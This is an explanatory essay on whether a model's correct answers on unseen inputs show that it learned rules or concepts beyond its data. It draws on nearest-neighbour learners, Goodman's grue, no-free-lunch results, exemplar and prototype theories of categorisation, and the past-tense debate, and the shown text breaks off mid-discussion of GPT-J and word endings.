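# Generalisation as evidence that a model has learned something not in its training data

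## The argument, its steps and the terms it uses

In machine learning, generalisation is correct performance on inputs that were not in a model's training data. A standard example is reading the handwritten digits in MNIST, a collection of images in use since the 1990s. It has 60,000 small grey pictures for training and 10,000 for testing, each labelled from 0 to 9. Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers until its outputs match the training labels. When the network is then given a test picture, such as a 7 written by someone whose handwriting was not in the training set, it outputs "7". A good network labels more than 99% of the test pictures correctly, although nobody programmed in a rule for recognising a 7.

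Many people conclude from successes like this one that the model must contain something its examples did not, such as a rule, a concept or a model of the world. They are sometimes right, although researchers still disagree about why large neural networks generalise at all. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, find little consensus on that question in computer science or anywhere else.

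The training set is the examples a learner receives before testing. A held-out input is a test input kept out of the training set. A feature is a property of inputs that a model computes and uses in its predictions. For digits, a feature might be a closed loop, which an 8 has and a 7 lacks. Memorisation means storing particular training examples in a recoverable form.

Memorisation and generalisation can go together. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes an experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on pictures with entirely random labels. The networks memorised the labels, yet networks of the same design generalise well when the labels are real. So a network's success on new pictures does not prove that it memorised nothing. It may have learned the structure common to most examples and also memorised the unusual ones,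 using the common structure unless a new picture is too close to a memorised example. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the argument from success to hidden knowledge runs like this:

1. The model is right on inputs absent from its training set.
2. Stored copies of the examples could not answer those inputs.
3. So the model encodes something beyond the examples.
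4. That something is a particular feature or rule of the world.

Steps 1 to 3 are sound, but they rule out only a lookup table, a system that stores question and answer pairs and can answer only the questions stored. A lookup table has no entry matching the stranger's 7, so it can at best guess. Anything that gets from stored examples to an answer for a new input counts as "something beyond the examples", including many things nobody would call a concept.

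Step 4 is a different kind of inference, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation, or abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) introduces it with an example in which Tim and Harry end their friendship in a terrible row, and someone then sees them jogging together. The best explanation is that they have made up, and most people would believe it, but it does not follow logically. If we also learn that they are former business partners who still have money matters to discuss, the conclusion loses its support, although every earlier fact still stands. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, raised the further worry that the reasoner chooses only among the explanations he has thought of. These may all be false, and then he has picked "the best of a bad lot".

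People who argue from generalisation risk choosing from a bad lot, because they often consider only two candidates, the lookup table and the rule they hope to find. Another candidate for digits is a program that compares a new picture with every stored picture, pixel by pixel, and copies the label of the closest. It labels about 97% of MNIST test digits correctly. Suppose a model gets ten held-out digits right, and that a model with a true grasp of digit shapes would always do so. A lookup table, which has to guess among ten labels when a picture isn't stored, would do so once in ten billion tries. The pixel-matcher would do so about 74 times in 100, since 0.97 multiplied by itself ten times is roughly 0.74. By Bayes' rule, the ten right answers favour the grasp of shapes over the lookup table by ten billion to one, but over the pixel-matcher by less than 1.4 to one.

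Testing more held-out digits of the same sort would slowly improve the odds, because the pixel-matcher does make mistakes. It would be quicker to test inputs on which the two candidates should give different answers. For example, the tester can shift each digit a few pixels to the side, which keeps its shape but spoils the pixel-by-pixel match.

### Three senses of "not in the training data"

The phrase on which step 1 rests has at least three meanings.

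Something is *absent as a copy* when the training set has no identical or near-identical item. The stranger's 7 is absent in this sense, though the training set has thousands of other 7s.

Something missing from the training data can be *unstated but implied* by it. For example, a training set might list the straight-line distances between all forty towns in a small, flat country, 780 pairs in all. No entry gives the position of any town, but the distances together determine the layout, and a person could draw it with a pair of compasses.

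It can also be *not implied*, when the items fit both its presence and its absence. The same 780 distances fit the true map and its mirror image equally well, so they don't determine whether the coast lies to the east or the west. If a model trained only on these distances draws the map the right way round, something other than the data determined which way round it went, even if it was only luck.

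These senses are easy to confuse. Suppose a researcher leaves fifty pairs out of the list, checks that they are gone, and finds that the trained model gives the missing distances correctly. The check shows that the data contained no copies of the fifty answers. The researcher then reports that the model has "learned something that was not in its data", by which he means a map of the towns, which the data implied but did not state. Readers take him to mean that the model contributed a new fact, which would require that the data did not imply it. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence, and the check for copies supports only the first, which is the weakest. The correct answers do not establish the second claim either, because a model without a map could get a missing distance roughly right by using the figure for a neighbouring town.

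Sceptics can also blur the difference between what the data states and what it implies. They can correctly say that the map "was all in the data", because the distances imply it, but a model still has to derive the map from those distances. Most of the interesting disputes about what models learn concern things the data implies but doesn't state, so both sides can say something true while meaning different things by "in the data".

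### A learner that keeps every example

The trouble with step 4 is easy to see in the simplest learner that generalises, because all of its workings are visible. Mitchell's *Instance-Based Learning* describes methods that build no general description of what they are learning. They store the training examples and generalise only when a query arrives, by comparing it with those examples. The simplest of these methods, nearest-neighbour classification, gives a query the label of the closest stored example.

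Suppose the training set is four points on a line, with red points at 1 and 2 and blue points at 8 and 9. The system is given a query at 3. The nearest red point is 1 away and the nearest blue point is 5 away, so the system answers "red", which we will assume is correct.

The first three steps are sound here. The number 3 was not in the training set, a lookup table could not have answered, and so the system contains something beyond its four examples. This is a distance rule, based on the idea that points close together on the line should share a colour. The rule came from the designer, not from the examples, which contained only four numbers and their colours.

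In further tests at 0, 4, 6 and 7, the system's behaviour perfectly fits the rule "red below 5, blue above", but the system does not store the number 5 anywhere. The boundary falls at 5 because 5 is halfway between 2 and 8, and adding a red point at 4 would move it. A supporter of step 4 might say that the system has discovered the rule. Whether the system "encodes" the rule is partly a question about words, but it would be a mistake to infer from the behaviour that the system holds the rule in a form separate from its examples.

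A different distance rule gives a different answer from the same examples. Suppose the numbers count the working days of a factory with a five-day week, starting on a Monday, and the distance between two days is how far apart they fall within the week. Days 3 and 8 are both Wednesdays, so the distance between them is zero.

| Stored point | Colour | Distance from 3 along the line | Distance from 3 within the working week |
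|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | red | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | blue | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | blue | 6 | 1 |

The system now answers "blue". It still gets all four training examples right, so those examples don't determine which distance to use. If the factory paints its products red on Mondays and Tuesdays and blue on Wednesdays and Thursdays, blue is the correct answer.

What the designer supplied is an inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency, due to its design and training method, to arrive at one rule rather than another when both fit the same data. "Bias" is not a criticism here. Psychologists have proposed that people sort things into categories in much the same way as this system, by similarity to remembered cases. They call such accounts exemplar models.

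### Why examples alone never fix the answer

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic reason to think that the factory example is not just a trick, and that data alone would not settle the matter even with many more examples or a ban on peculiar distances. An object is *grue* if someone examines it before a certain future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Suppose a gemologist examines many emeralds before *t* and finds that all of them are green. They are all grue as well, so these observations support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as they support "all emeralds are green". The two hypotheses predict different colours for any emerald first examined after *t*.

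The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition includes a date. Let *bleen* be the reverse of grue, blue before *t* and green afterwards. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so to that speaker "green" would be the word with a date in it. The two languages are completely symmetrical, so no test of the words' form can show which ones are suitable for making predictions. Goodman's own answer was that "green" wins because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. This may well be how people choose, but the choice then depends on their habits, which they did not get from observing the emeralds.

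A similar point about learning machines follows from the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results that people often overstate. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tried six kinds and found none tasty. Each of the other two kinds may be tasty or not, which gives four combinations. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both kinds in one combination, right about only one kind in two combinations, and wrong about both in the fourth.

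David Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems in the 1990s, gave every such possibility equal weight. He found that all learners then have the same average error on unseen cases, and concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent. But the equal weighting already assumes that the bowls one has tried teach nothing about the others, and critics replied that this describes a universe in which learning is impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald drop the assumption and keep a weaker statement, which is enough for this argument. They say that for any learner that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. With a fixed set of examples, one such situation is that the truth about the unseen cases is the opposite of whatever the learner predicts. A second learner that always predicts those true answers, whatever the data, will then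 be right about all of them.

The words "nothing but data" exclude many standard methods, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue take two inputs, the data and a model. A model here is an explicit set of candidate rules that someone chose for the problem. Such a method can be the best way to use the data given the model, and nobody has to show that it suits every possible world. The nearest-neighbour system fits this description well enough if we count its distance rule as the second input.

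### A classifier that could have learned the wrong thing

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a neural network version of the oatmeal and emerald puzzles. A network is trained to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph. The network may have learned "cat or dog", or it may equally have learned "cat or dog, reversed if the top-left pixel is not red". Both rules fit all the training data, but they give opposite answers for a cat with a yellow top-left pixel. A network can represent the second rule nearly as easily as the first.

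The two rules also agree on every held-out photograph with a red corner. If the held-out photographs come from the same source as the training set, they all have one, so even a million correct answers would not favour one rule over the other. The photograph with the yellow corner is an out-of-distribution input, meaning a test input of a kind that the process producing the training set would rarely or never produce. Only inputs like it can separate the two rules. Aaronson and colleagues remark that no one seriously expects a practical system to fail in this silly way. The photographs give no reason for that confidence, so it rests on a belief about which rules networks tend to learn.

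They propose that learners should prefer sparse rules, which depend on few features. A "feature" here is a coordinate of the input, such as a pixel, whether or not a model uses it. In their version of the emerald puzzle, the input has two coordinates, the time and the type of stone. "Green" depends only on the type of stone, while "grue" also depends on the time, so a learner restricted to one coordinate cannot learn grue.

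They prove a theorem to go with this. Suppose that inputs have *n* coordinates and that the true rule uses at most *k* of them. Let the learner consider only rules that also use at most *k*, and give it *m* training examples, where

$$m \ge C\,\frac{\mathrm{VCdim}(\mathcal{H}_k) + k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}.$$

*C* is a constant. The VC dimension, which measures how flexible the candidate rules are, is the size of the largest set of inputs that they can label in every possible way. The term *k* log *n* accounts for not knowing in advance which coordinates matter. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate rule that fits all the examples has an error of at most ε, both on the training distribution and on any test distribution that agrees with it on every coordinate that either the true rule or the learned rule uses. The two distributions can differ in any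 way on the other coordinates.

The theorem's condition has to cover the coordinates that the learned rule uses. Suppose the true rule is "copy coordinate 1", and coordinate 2 is always 0 in training. The rule "copy coordinate 1, but reverse it when coordinate 2 is 1" then fits every training example, so a learner allowed to use two coordinates may pick it. If coordinate 2 is always 1 in the test, this rule is wrong every time. The theorem doesn't apply here, because the training and test distributions differ on a coordinate that the learned rule uses.

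Sparsity solves Goodman's puzzle only for someone who has already chosen the coordinates. If "type of stone" is replaced with a coordinate that records the type before *t* and its opposite afterwards, the "grue" rule needs one coordinate and the "green" rule needs two. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge this. Their first assumption is that the world comes to us through distinguished features, such as separate channels for sight and sound. They also extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few directions in the input space, so that rotating the coordinates makes no difference. However, swapping green for grue is not a rotation, so the extension does not remove the problem. Their result still depends on the choice of coordinates, just as the nearest-neighbour system's predictions depended on its distance rule.

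Aaronson and colleagues also ran a small experiment on census data. They trained a simple statistical model to predict whether people in California earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on people in Texas. They varied a penalty to control how many of 711 columns of data the model used, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rates for the two income groups. With about 102 columns, the model scored 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 702, it scored 87.6% and 77.3%. The scores on Californians alone would not have shown that the model with more columns depended on something that did not carry over to Texas. The experiment does not verify the theorem's condition, because the measurements compared the states one column at a time, and the researchers claim only an association between sparsity and success out of distribution.

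### Fit between the learner and the data

If every learner has preferences, and no set of preferences suits every situation, then success on new inputs must depend on how well the learner's preferences match the situation. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this match as an inner product of two vectors, which governs the performance of any supervised learner. One vector reflects the learner and the other the world, and each has one entry for every possible true rule. The inner product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so the learner does well when both vectors give high weight to the same rules.

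Batterman and Woodward argue that neural networks generalise from photographs because the usual training method suits the structure of the images. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, except at the edges of objects, where it jumps. The training method, which adjusts the network's internal numbers step by step to reduce the error, tends to select functions that change little over short distances. Batterman and Woodward use the random labels again to answer the objection that this tendency just restricts which functions a network can learn, and so explains generalisation without the data. The same network, with the same tendency, fits both real and random labels during training but generalises only from the real ones. Since the network did not change, the difference must come from the data.

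Tables of numbers have no counterpart to the smooth patches of a photograph. In the studies that Batterman and Woodward review, neural networks did considerably worse on tables than methods based on decision trees, which tend towards solutions that suit tables better.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points to Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. The method's guarantees suggest that one general preference for simplicity is enough for learning wherever the data are themselves simple. Batterman and Woodward deny that any single ranking of hypotheses could track successful generalisation on data of every kind, and they suspect that "simplicity", where it helps, stands in for facts about a particular subject. Both positions make successful learning depend on what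 the world is like, since the first requires simple data, but they disagree about how much of the world one preference can cover. For practical networks, the evidence from tabular data favours Batterman and Woodward. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so its guarantees do not automatically apply to machines that people can build.

In the nearest-neighbour system, a person chose the distance rule and could explain the choice. A neural network's preferences come from its architecture and training, and mostly nobody intended them. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* collects several proposals about how they arise. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a network with random internal numbers is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. Saxe and colleagues found that structure shared by many examples tends to outpace the quirks of single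 examples during training, because all the examples that share it push the network the same way, while a quirk gets only an occasional push. These tendencies exist before training starts. If a network gets something right that its data did not imply, they are an obvious possible source, though information theory limits how much a model can get from anything besides its data.

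## Dot patterns whose average was never shown

Anyone can look inside the nearest-neighbour system and see that it stores no rule. Psychologists can't do this with people, so they have had to choose between explanations by studying what people get right and wrong. One of their longest-running arguments of this kind is about patterns of dots.

The experimenter scatters nine dots at random on a grid, and this pattern becomes the prototype of a category. Moving each dot a short way in a random direction produces a distortion of the prototype. Volunteers see distortions of two or three prototypes, one at a time, guess which category each belongs to, and learn the right answer after each guess. They don't see the prototypes during training, and nobody tells them that prototypes exist. Once they can sort the training patterns, they take a test that mixes those patterns with new distortions and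 the prototypes.

Michael Posner and Steven Keele published the classic experiments of this type in 1968 and 1970. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) summarises the findings of these and similar studies. People classified the prototypes almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they had studied, and better than other new patterns. When tested several days later, they had forgotten more about the studied patterns than about the prototypes.

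An experiment by Hu and Nosofsky (2022), in *Exemplar-Model Account of Categorization and Recognition When Training Instances Never Repeat*, shows the size of the effect. One group of students repeatedly studied the same 15 patterns, while another never saw the same pattern twice. The table gives the percentage of test patterns that each group categorised correctly, using figures from Gorman (2024), *Combined Experiments*. Guessing would score 33%.

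| Training | Studied patterns | Prototypes | New, low distortion | New, medium distortion | New, high distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same patterns repeated | 91 | 91 | 88 | 82 | 73 |
| No pattern repeated | 84 | 91 | 86 | 82 | 72 |

The training set contains no copy of the prototype, but the training patterns do imply it, at least roughly. If someone averages the distortions dot by dot, the random shifts tend to cancel out. Averaging three distortions reduces the typical error in a dot's position to about 58% of what it is in a single distortion, and averaging nine reduces it to a third. The dispute is over what people do with this information.

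Posner and Keele argued that people abstract the prototype very efficiently from the patterns they have stored. In the abstract of their 1968 paper, reprinted by Psychology Software Tools, they add that they could not tell whether this happens while people study the patterns or only when they first see the prototype in the test. In the second case, people might start the test with only the examples in memory.

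### Sorting without a stored prototype

Medin and Schaffer built a theory on that possibility. In their context model, a person stores only the training examples and sorts a new item by its similarity to all of them. Each difference between two items multiplies their similarity by a number between 0 and 1. If that number is 0.3, items with one difference have a similarity of 0.3, and items with two have a similarity of 0.09. The chance that the person answers "category A" is the item's total similarity to the stored members of A, divided by its total similarity to everything stored.

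A prototype does well under this rule, even without its own entry in memory, because it is usually close to many members of its own category and to no members of other categories.

The model also explains the slower forgetting, which had looked like good evidence for a separate, longer-lasting summary. Medin and Schaffer give an example in which each item is a string of four 0s and 1s. Category A contains 1111, 1110 and 0001, and category B contains 0000, 0011 and 1100. They treat forgetting as a loss of distinctness, so each difference between items counts for less and the similarity number rises. When that number is 0.1, the formula gives a 90% chance of sorting the studied item 0011 correctly, and 91% for the new item 1000, which also belongs in B. When it is 0.4, the studied item falls to 66% and the new item to 69%. (Medin and Schaffer print 63% for the studied item, but their formula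 gives 66%.) The studied item relied on an exact match with its own stored copy, and as the items become less distinct, its near neighbour 0001 in category A starts to interfere. The new item has two near neighbours in its own category and none in the other.

Both theories fit the results so far. To separate them, Medin and Schaffer designed categories in which two items were equally central but had different neighbours. In one experiment, 1111 was the centre of one category and 0000 was the centre of the other. The training set also contained 0100, in the same category as 0000, and 1011, in the opposite category from 1111. If people compare items with a prototype and give every property equal weight, the two central items should be equally easy. If people compare items with stored examples, 0000 should be easier, because its closest neighbour has the same label. Across four experiments of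 this general kind, the context model consistently accounted for the results better than models that add up the evidence from separate properties, including prototype models. The experiments used geometric shapes and simple drawn faces rather than dots.

### How MINERVA 2 recovers the average

Hintzman (1986) took the same idea further in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* with a computer simulation called MINERVA 2, which stores a separate trace of every experience, even exact repeats.

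Each trace is a list of features with the value +1, −1 or 0, where 0 means "unknown". For a dot pattern, some of the features describe the pattern and the rest encode the name of its category. Retrieval begins with a cue, which is another list of the same length. The model compares the cue *P* with every trace *T* at once, and the similarity of trace *i* to the cue is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_j P_j\,T_{ij}.$$

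The sum adds 1 for each feature on which cue and trace agree and subtracts 1 for each on which they disagree. *N* is the number of features that are not 0 in both. The model then cubes the similarity to get the trace's activation, *A* = *S*³. Cubing suppresses weak matches. Traces with similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 get activations of 0.512 and 0.008, so the better match counts 64 times as much instead of four times. Finally, the model multiplies each trace by its activation and adds up the results, feature by feature:

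$$C_j = \sum_i A_i\,T_{ij}.$$

Hintzman calls this sum the echo, and it is all that comes back from memory.

Suppose each pattern has five features and each category name has another five. The prototype is + − + + −. Memory holds three traces, each containing the category name and a distortion of the prototype with a different feature flipped. The cue is the name, with zeros in place of the pattern. It matches each trace on the five name features out of ten, so each similarity is 0.5 and each activation is 0.125.

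| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (not stored) | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Trace A | **−1** | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Trace B | +1 | **+1** | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Trace C | +1 | −1 | **−1** | +1 | −1 |
| Echo | +0.125 | −0.125 | +0.125 | +0.375 | −0.375 |

The echo has the same signs as the prototype because two of the three traces have the prototype's sign on each of the first three features, and all three have it on the last two. The prototype appears when the cue activates many traces equally. If the cue is instead the pattern in trace A without a name, trace A has an activation of 0.125 and the other two have 0.001 each, so the echo is almost a copy of trace A.

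Hintzman's simulation used 13 pattern features and made each distortion by flipping the sign of four of them. With nine distortions in memory, the category name produced an echo whose correlation with the prototype averaged 0.79. With three distortions, the average was 0.62. In the example Hintzman illustrates, the echo had the wrong sign on only one feature, so it was closer to the prototype than any stored distortion was.

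To sort a pattern, the model uses it as the cue and reads the name from the echo. In the five-feature example, a studied pattern returns the name with a strength of 0.127 and the prototype returns it with a strength of 0.081, so the studied pattern has the advantage while memory is fresh. If any one of the three traces disappears, the prototype keeps two thirds of its support. A studied pattern keeps nearly all of its support if another trace disappears, but if its own does, the strength drops to 0.002 and the model is practically guessing. Hintzman likewise explains that prototypes are forgotten more slowly because they have more backing from other traces, although the studied pattern has the best single match. When Hintzman erased three quarters of the stored features at random, performance fell less on prototypes than on studied patterns, as it does with people. The model forgot faster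 than people do, although storing six copies of each pattern reduced the difference. Hintzman was trying to reproduce the general trends, not the exact human scores.

When people have to sort random patterns that belong to no category, they put more of them in the categories with more training examples. This is awkward for prototype theory, because if a large category gives people a more accurate prototype, they should be better at rejecting random patterns from it. MINERVA 2 also reproduces this result, because a large category has more traces that might happen to resemble a random pattern. The model put 22%, 31% and 34% of random patterns in its categories of three, six and nine examples.

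Posner and Keele's other argument for abstraction was that people who trained on more varied distortions were better at sorting highly distorted new patterns. Hintzman pointed out that people in these experiments trained until they reached a set score, so those with the harder, more varied patterns got much more practice. In a 2024 experiment by Hu and Nosofsky, which Gorman also tabulates, everyone had the same 270 training trials, and students who trained on mild distortions sorted 64% of highly distorted new patterns correctly, against 51% for those who trained on strong distortions.

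### Learning from patterns that never repeat

An exemplar model would struggle to explain how people could learn a category while remembering none of its members. Homa, Blair and colleagues argued in *Learning concepts when instances never repeat* (2018) that people can do this. In their first experiment, 58 students learned three categories over 300 trials. One group saw the same 15 patterns 20 times each, and the other saw 300 different patterns once each. The second group learned about as fast as the first and did at least as well on new patterns afterwards.

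In a second experiment, the students trained and then had to say whether each test pattern was old or new. The table shows how often they answered "old".

| Training | Studied patterns | New patterns, same categories | New patterns, other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same patterns repeated | 90% | 62% | 15% |
| No pattern repeated | 77% | 78% | 19% |

Students who had seen each pattern once could tell which patterns belonged to the categories they had learned, but not which ones they had seen. Patterns from the last few minutes of training were no more familiar to them than earlier ones. The patterns from other categories may have led the students to answer "old" to anything that looked like a category member, so a third experiment left those patterns out. Students who saw each pattern once still could not tell old patterns from new ones, and they answered "old" to 92% of the prototypes,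 which none of them had seen.

Homa and colleagues concluded that people form a prototype early in training and keep revising it, and need not store the examples. They also argued that exemplar models predict faster learning when patterns repeat, because a repeated pattern exactly matches its own earlier traces, and that this prediction is wrong.

Hu and Nosofsky replied that exemplar models, which store every pattern, still predict good classification together with poor recognition. In these models, recognition depends on a pattern's total similarity to everything in memory, while classification depends on how that total divides between the categories. Recognition is poor because one exact match adds very little to the total after a long training session without repeats.

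A person could have a trace of every pattern in memory and still fail the recognition test. This follows from a rough calculation with figures that Homa and colleagues use to illustrate exemplar models. They put the distance between two patterns at 0.72 if they share a category and 1.60 if they don't, and similarity falls off exponentially with distance. At one of the rates of decline they consider, the similarities are about 0.24 and 0.04, and a pattern's similarity to itself is 1. Suppose memory holds 225 different patterns, 75 in each of three categories. A new pattern has a total similarity of 17.8 to its own category and 6.1 to the other two together, so a person who chooses in proportion to these totals will categorise it correctly 74% of the time. A studied pattern matches one stored pattern exactly, which raises its total similarity across all three categories by only 3%, from 23.9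 to 24.6. If the person had instead seen 15 patterns 15 times each, every studied pattern would have 15 exact matches, and its total would be 48% higher than a new pattern's.

This greatly weakens the argument from the recognition result, but the argument about learning speed needed new data. Homa and colleagues had found no overall difference between the groups in any of their three experiments. In Hu and Nosofsky's own version, with 89 students, the group with repeated patterns learned substantially faster, as exemplar models predict. Their exemplar model also reproduced many of the differences between types of test pattern.

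### What is still in dispute

The two laboratories disagree about how repetition affects learning speed. One side has three experiments and the other has a replication with contrary results, which is not enough evidence to settle the question.

Exemplar models also predict a more gradual fall in performance than prototype models do as test patterns get further from the prototype. The studied patterns surround the prototype at some distance, so a small step away from the centre takes a test pattern closer to some of them and further from others. In Homa and colleagues' materials, a medium distortion moves each dot by 2.8 units on average and a low distortion moves it by 1.2. The prototype is therefore about 2.8 units per dot from each studied medium distortion, and a new low distortion is about 3.0 units away (by Pythagoras, since random shifts in many dimensions are nearly at right angles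 to each other). Because these distances are so similar, an exemplar model predicts that the prototype and the new low distortion will be almost equally good members of the category.

*Distinguishing Prototype-Based and Exemplar-Based Processes in Dot-Pattern Category Learning* confirmed the contrast using people's own ratings of how similar the patterns look. *Exemplar Theory's Predicted Typicality Gradient Can Be Tested and Disconfirmed* argues that the typicality gradient in an influential version of the dot task is too steep for any exemplar model, even a more flexible one. Safa Zaki and Robert Nosofsky have replied in two papers. In *False prototype enhancement effects in dot pattern categorization*, they object that some experiments with strong prototype effects did not separate being the prototype from other properties of the particular patterns used, so part of the steepness may come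 from those properties. In *A high-distortion enhancement effect in the prototype-learning paradigm*, they argue that what people learn during the test itself can change the results dramatically. A test with many patterns close to the prototype may teach people where the centre of the category is.

People may well use both methods. Hintzman's theory allows for this, because someone who consciously thinks about an echo would also store a trace of that experience, and so could have an abstraction in memory.

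Nobody disputes that people can sort a prototype correctly without having seen it, or that a memory containing only examples can do the same. This is the important result for step 4 of the argument, because it means that correct sorting gives little reason to believe in a stored prototype. The slower forgetting of the prototype seemed to give a better reason, until Medin and Schaffer and then Hintzman showed that stored examples produce it too. The better evidence comes from experiments where the two theories predict different results, such as those on near neighbours and on the steepness of the fall.

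Exemplar models still need more than the examples. MINERVA 2 needs a list of features to compare anything, and Hintzman assumes that people do not learn the basic ones from experience. The context model needs a weight for each property, which can change with a person's attention. As with the factory's working days, the choice of measure can change the answers. A dot pattern moved an inch to the left is far from the original if similarity depends on where the dots are on the screen, but identical to it if similarity depends on the distances between the dots.

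## Invented words and the question of rules

Linguists had a similar problem to the dot-pattern psychologists, because people constantly produce words they have never heard. An English speaker can form the plural of a new noun at once, and might do so by applying a rule or by following the pattern of similar words.

In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko published *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, a paper about an experiment with invented words. She showed a child a picture of a bird-like animal and said, "This is a wug." Then she showed two of them and left the child to finish the sentence "There are two ...". Eighty children aged four to seven completed the whole test, and 14 more completed part of it. Berko used the answers of twelve adults, all college graduates, as the standard for a correct answer.

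The children gave the right plural for "wug" 91% of the time, and scored between 79% and 86% on "lun", "tor", "heaf" and "kra". They did much worse on plurals that need an extra syllable, with 36% for "tasses" and 28% for "nizzes". Berko argued that children who had only memorised words would have had no answer, since nobody had told them the plural of "wug". The children's answers were orderly even when they were wrong, so she concluded that they had rules for extending what they knew.

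Berko checked which rule the children had learned. The plural of "wug" ends in a *z* sound and the plural of "bik" ends in an *s* sound, but a child who knows only that some hissing sound is needed will get both right, because English doesn't allow *gs* or *kz* at the end of a word. After a vowel, or after *l*, *n* or *r*, English allows either sound, as in "hens" and "hence". Berko therefore looked at the plurals of "kra", "lun" and "tor", where the child has to choose, and found that no child chose *s*.

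Two of her other results don't fit the idea of one general rule. In the first, 91% of the children could say "glasses", but only 36% could say "tasses". Most of the rest said "two tass", as if a word ending in a hiss were already plural. In the second, three quarters of the adults gave "glang" or "glung" as the past tense of the invented verb "gling". They followed the pattern of only about ten common verbs, such as "ring" and "cling", instead of adding the regular "-ed", which applies to far more verbs.

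### A network that learned the past tense

The past tense became the subject of a long dispute in the 1980s. Children learning English often say "came" correctly at first, later say "comed" or "camed", and eventually go back to "came". Many researchers took the errors as evidence of a rule, because children don't hear "camed" from adults.

Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), showed that a simple neural network could do the same. Its 460 input units represented the sounds of a verb in overlapping groups of three, and its 460 output units represented the sounds of the past tense. Every input unit was connected to every output unit, and all the connections started at zero. When an output unit was wrong, the training method slightly strengthened or weakened its connections from the active input units. Neither the network nor the training method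 contained a statement such as "add -ed".

They first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and it learned these well. Then they added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular. The network started to give irregular verbs regular endings, and for about twenty rounds of training these wrong forms were stronger than the right ones. It then recovered, as children do. The regular verbs had pushed the shared connections towards "-ed", and the network needed more practice to learn the exceptions again.

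Rumelhart and McClelland then tested the network on 86 verbs that were not in its training set. It produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", but also "weeped" and "clinged". Of the 72 regular verbs, it gave only the correct form for 48, both the correct form and a wrong one for 12, only wrong forms for 6, and no clear answer for the other 6. They compared the network to a honeycomb, which has a regular shape that a rule can describe, even though the rule isn't stated anywhere in the wax or the forces on it.

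Pinker and Prince replied in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) that the network had not learned the past tense. They counted 24 of the 72 verbs as failures because the network gave either a strong wrong answer or no answer. Its answers for "mail" included "membled", and it had no clear answer for "jump" or "pump". They attributed the failures to the network having no way to represent a verb independently of its sounds. A speaker who knows the rule can add "-ed" to a verb unlike any other, but the network could use only connections trained on particular sounds. Pinker and Prince proposed that people use a rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones, as two separate systems.

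Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that Berko's children were not perfect either, since they gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that children outgrow this difficulty, and that no adult has trouble forming the past tense of "soak".

The failures on "jump" and "pump" are good evidence that this network did not have the general rule. They don't show that people have it, or that a better network could not learn it. The network's successes show that a system can answer correctly on new verbs, and make errors like "camed", without a stated rule. Like Hintzman's simulation of memory for dot patterns, the network weakened the argument from success by providing a working alternative.

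The two sides did differ in other predictions. McClelland and Patterson write in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* that the two-system theory predicts children acquire the regular ending suddenly and apply it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, while the network theory predicts the opposite. After 25 years of debate, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) wrote that it was not clear which side had won.

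### Adjectives on which the theories disagree

Language models revived the question. Researchers often took a model's correct grammar on new sentences as evidence that it had inferred rules. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, objected that most of this work used very regular patterns, for which a rule and a comparison with stored examples give the same answers. Like the photographs with a red corner, such patterns can't show which of the two a model is using.

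They chose a pattern that is regular for some words and variable for others. English turns adjectives into nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*. Adjectives in *-able* usually take *-ity*, as in "availability", and adjectives in *-ish* take *-ness*, as in "selfishness". Adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* can take either suffix, as in "sensitivity" and "luminousness".

Hofmann and colleagues mainly tested GPT-J, a 2021 language model whose training text is public. They invented 50 adjectives for each of the four endings, including "tegornable" and "friquish". They checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the training text, so GPT-J could not have copied the answers from it. They then used 12 prompts to measure which of the two nouns GPT-J gave the higher probability.

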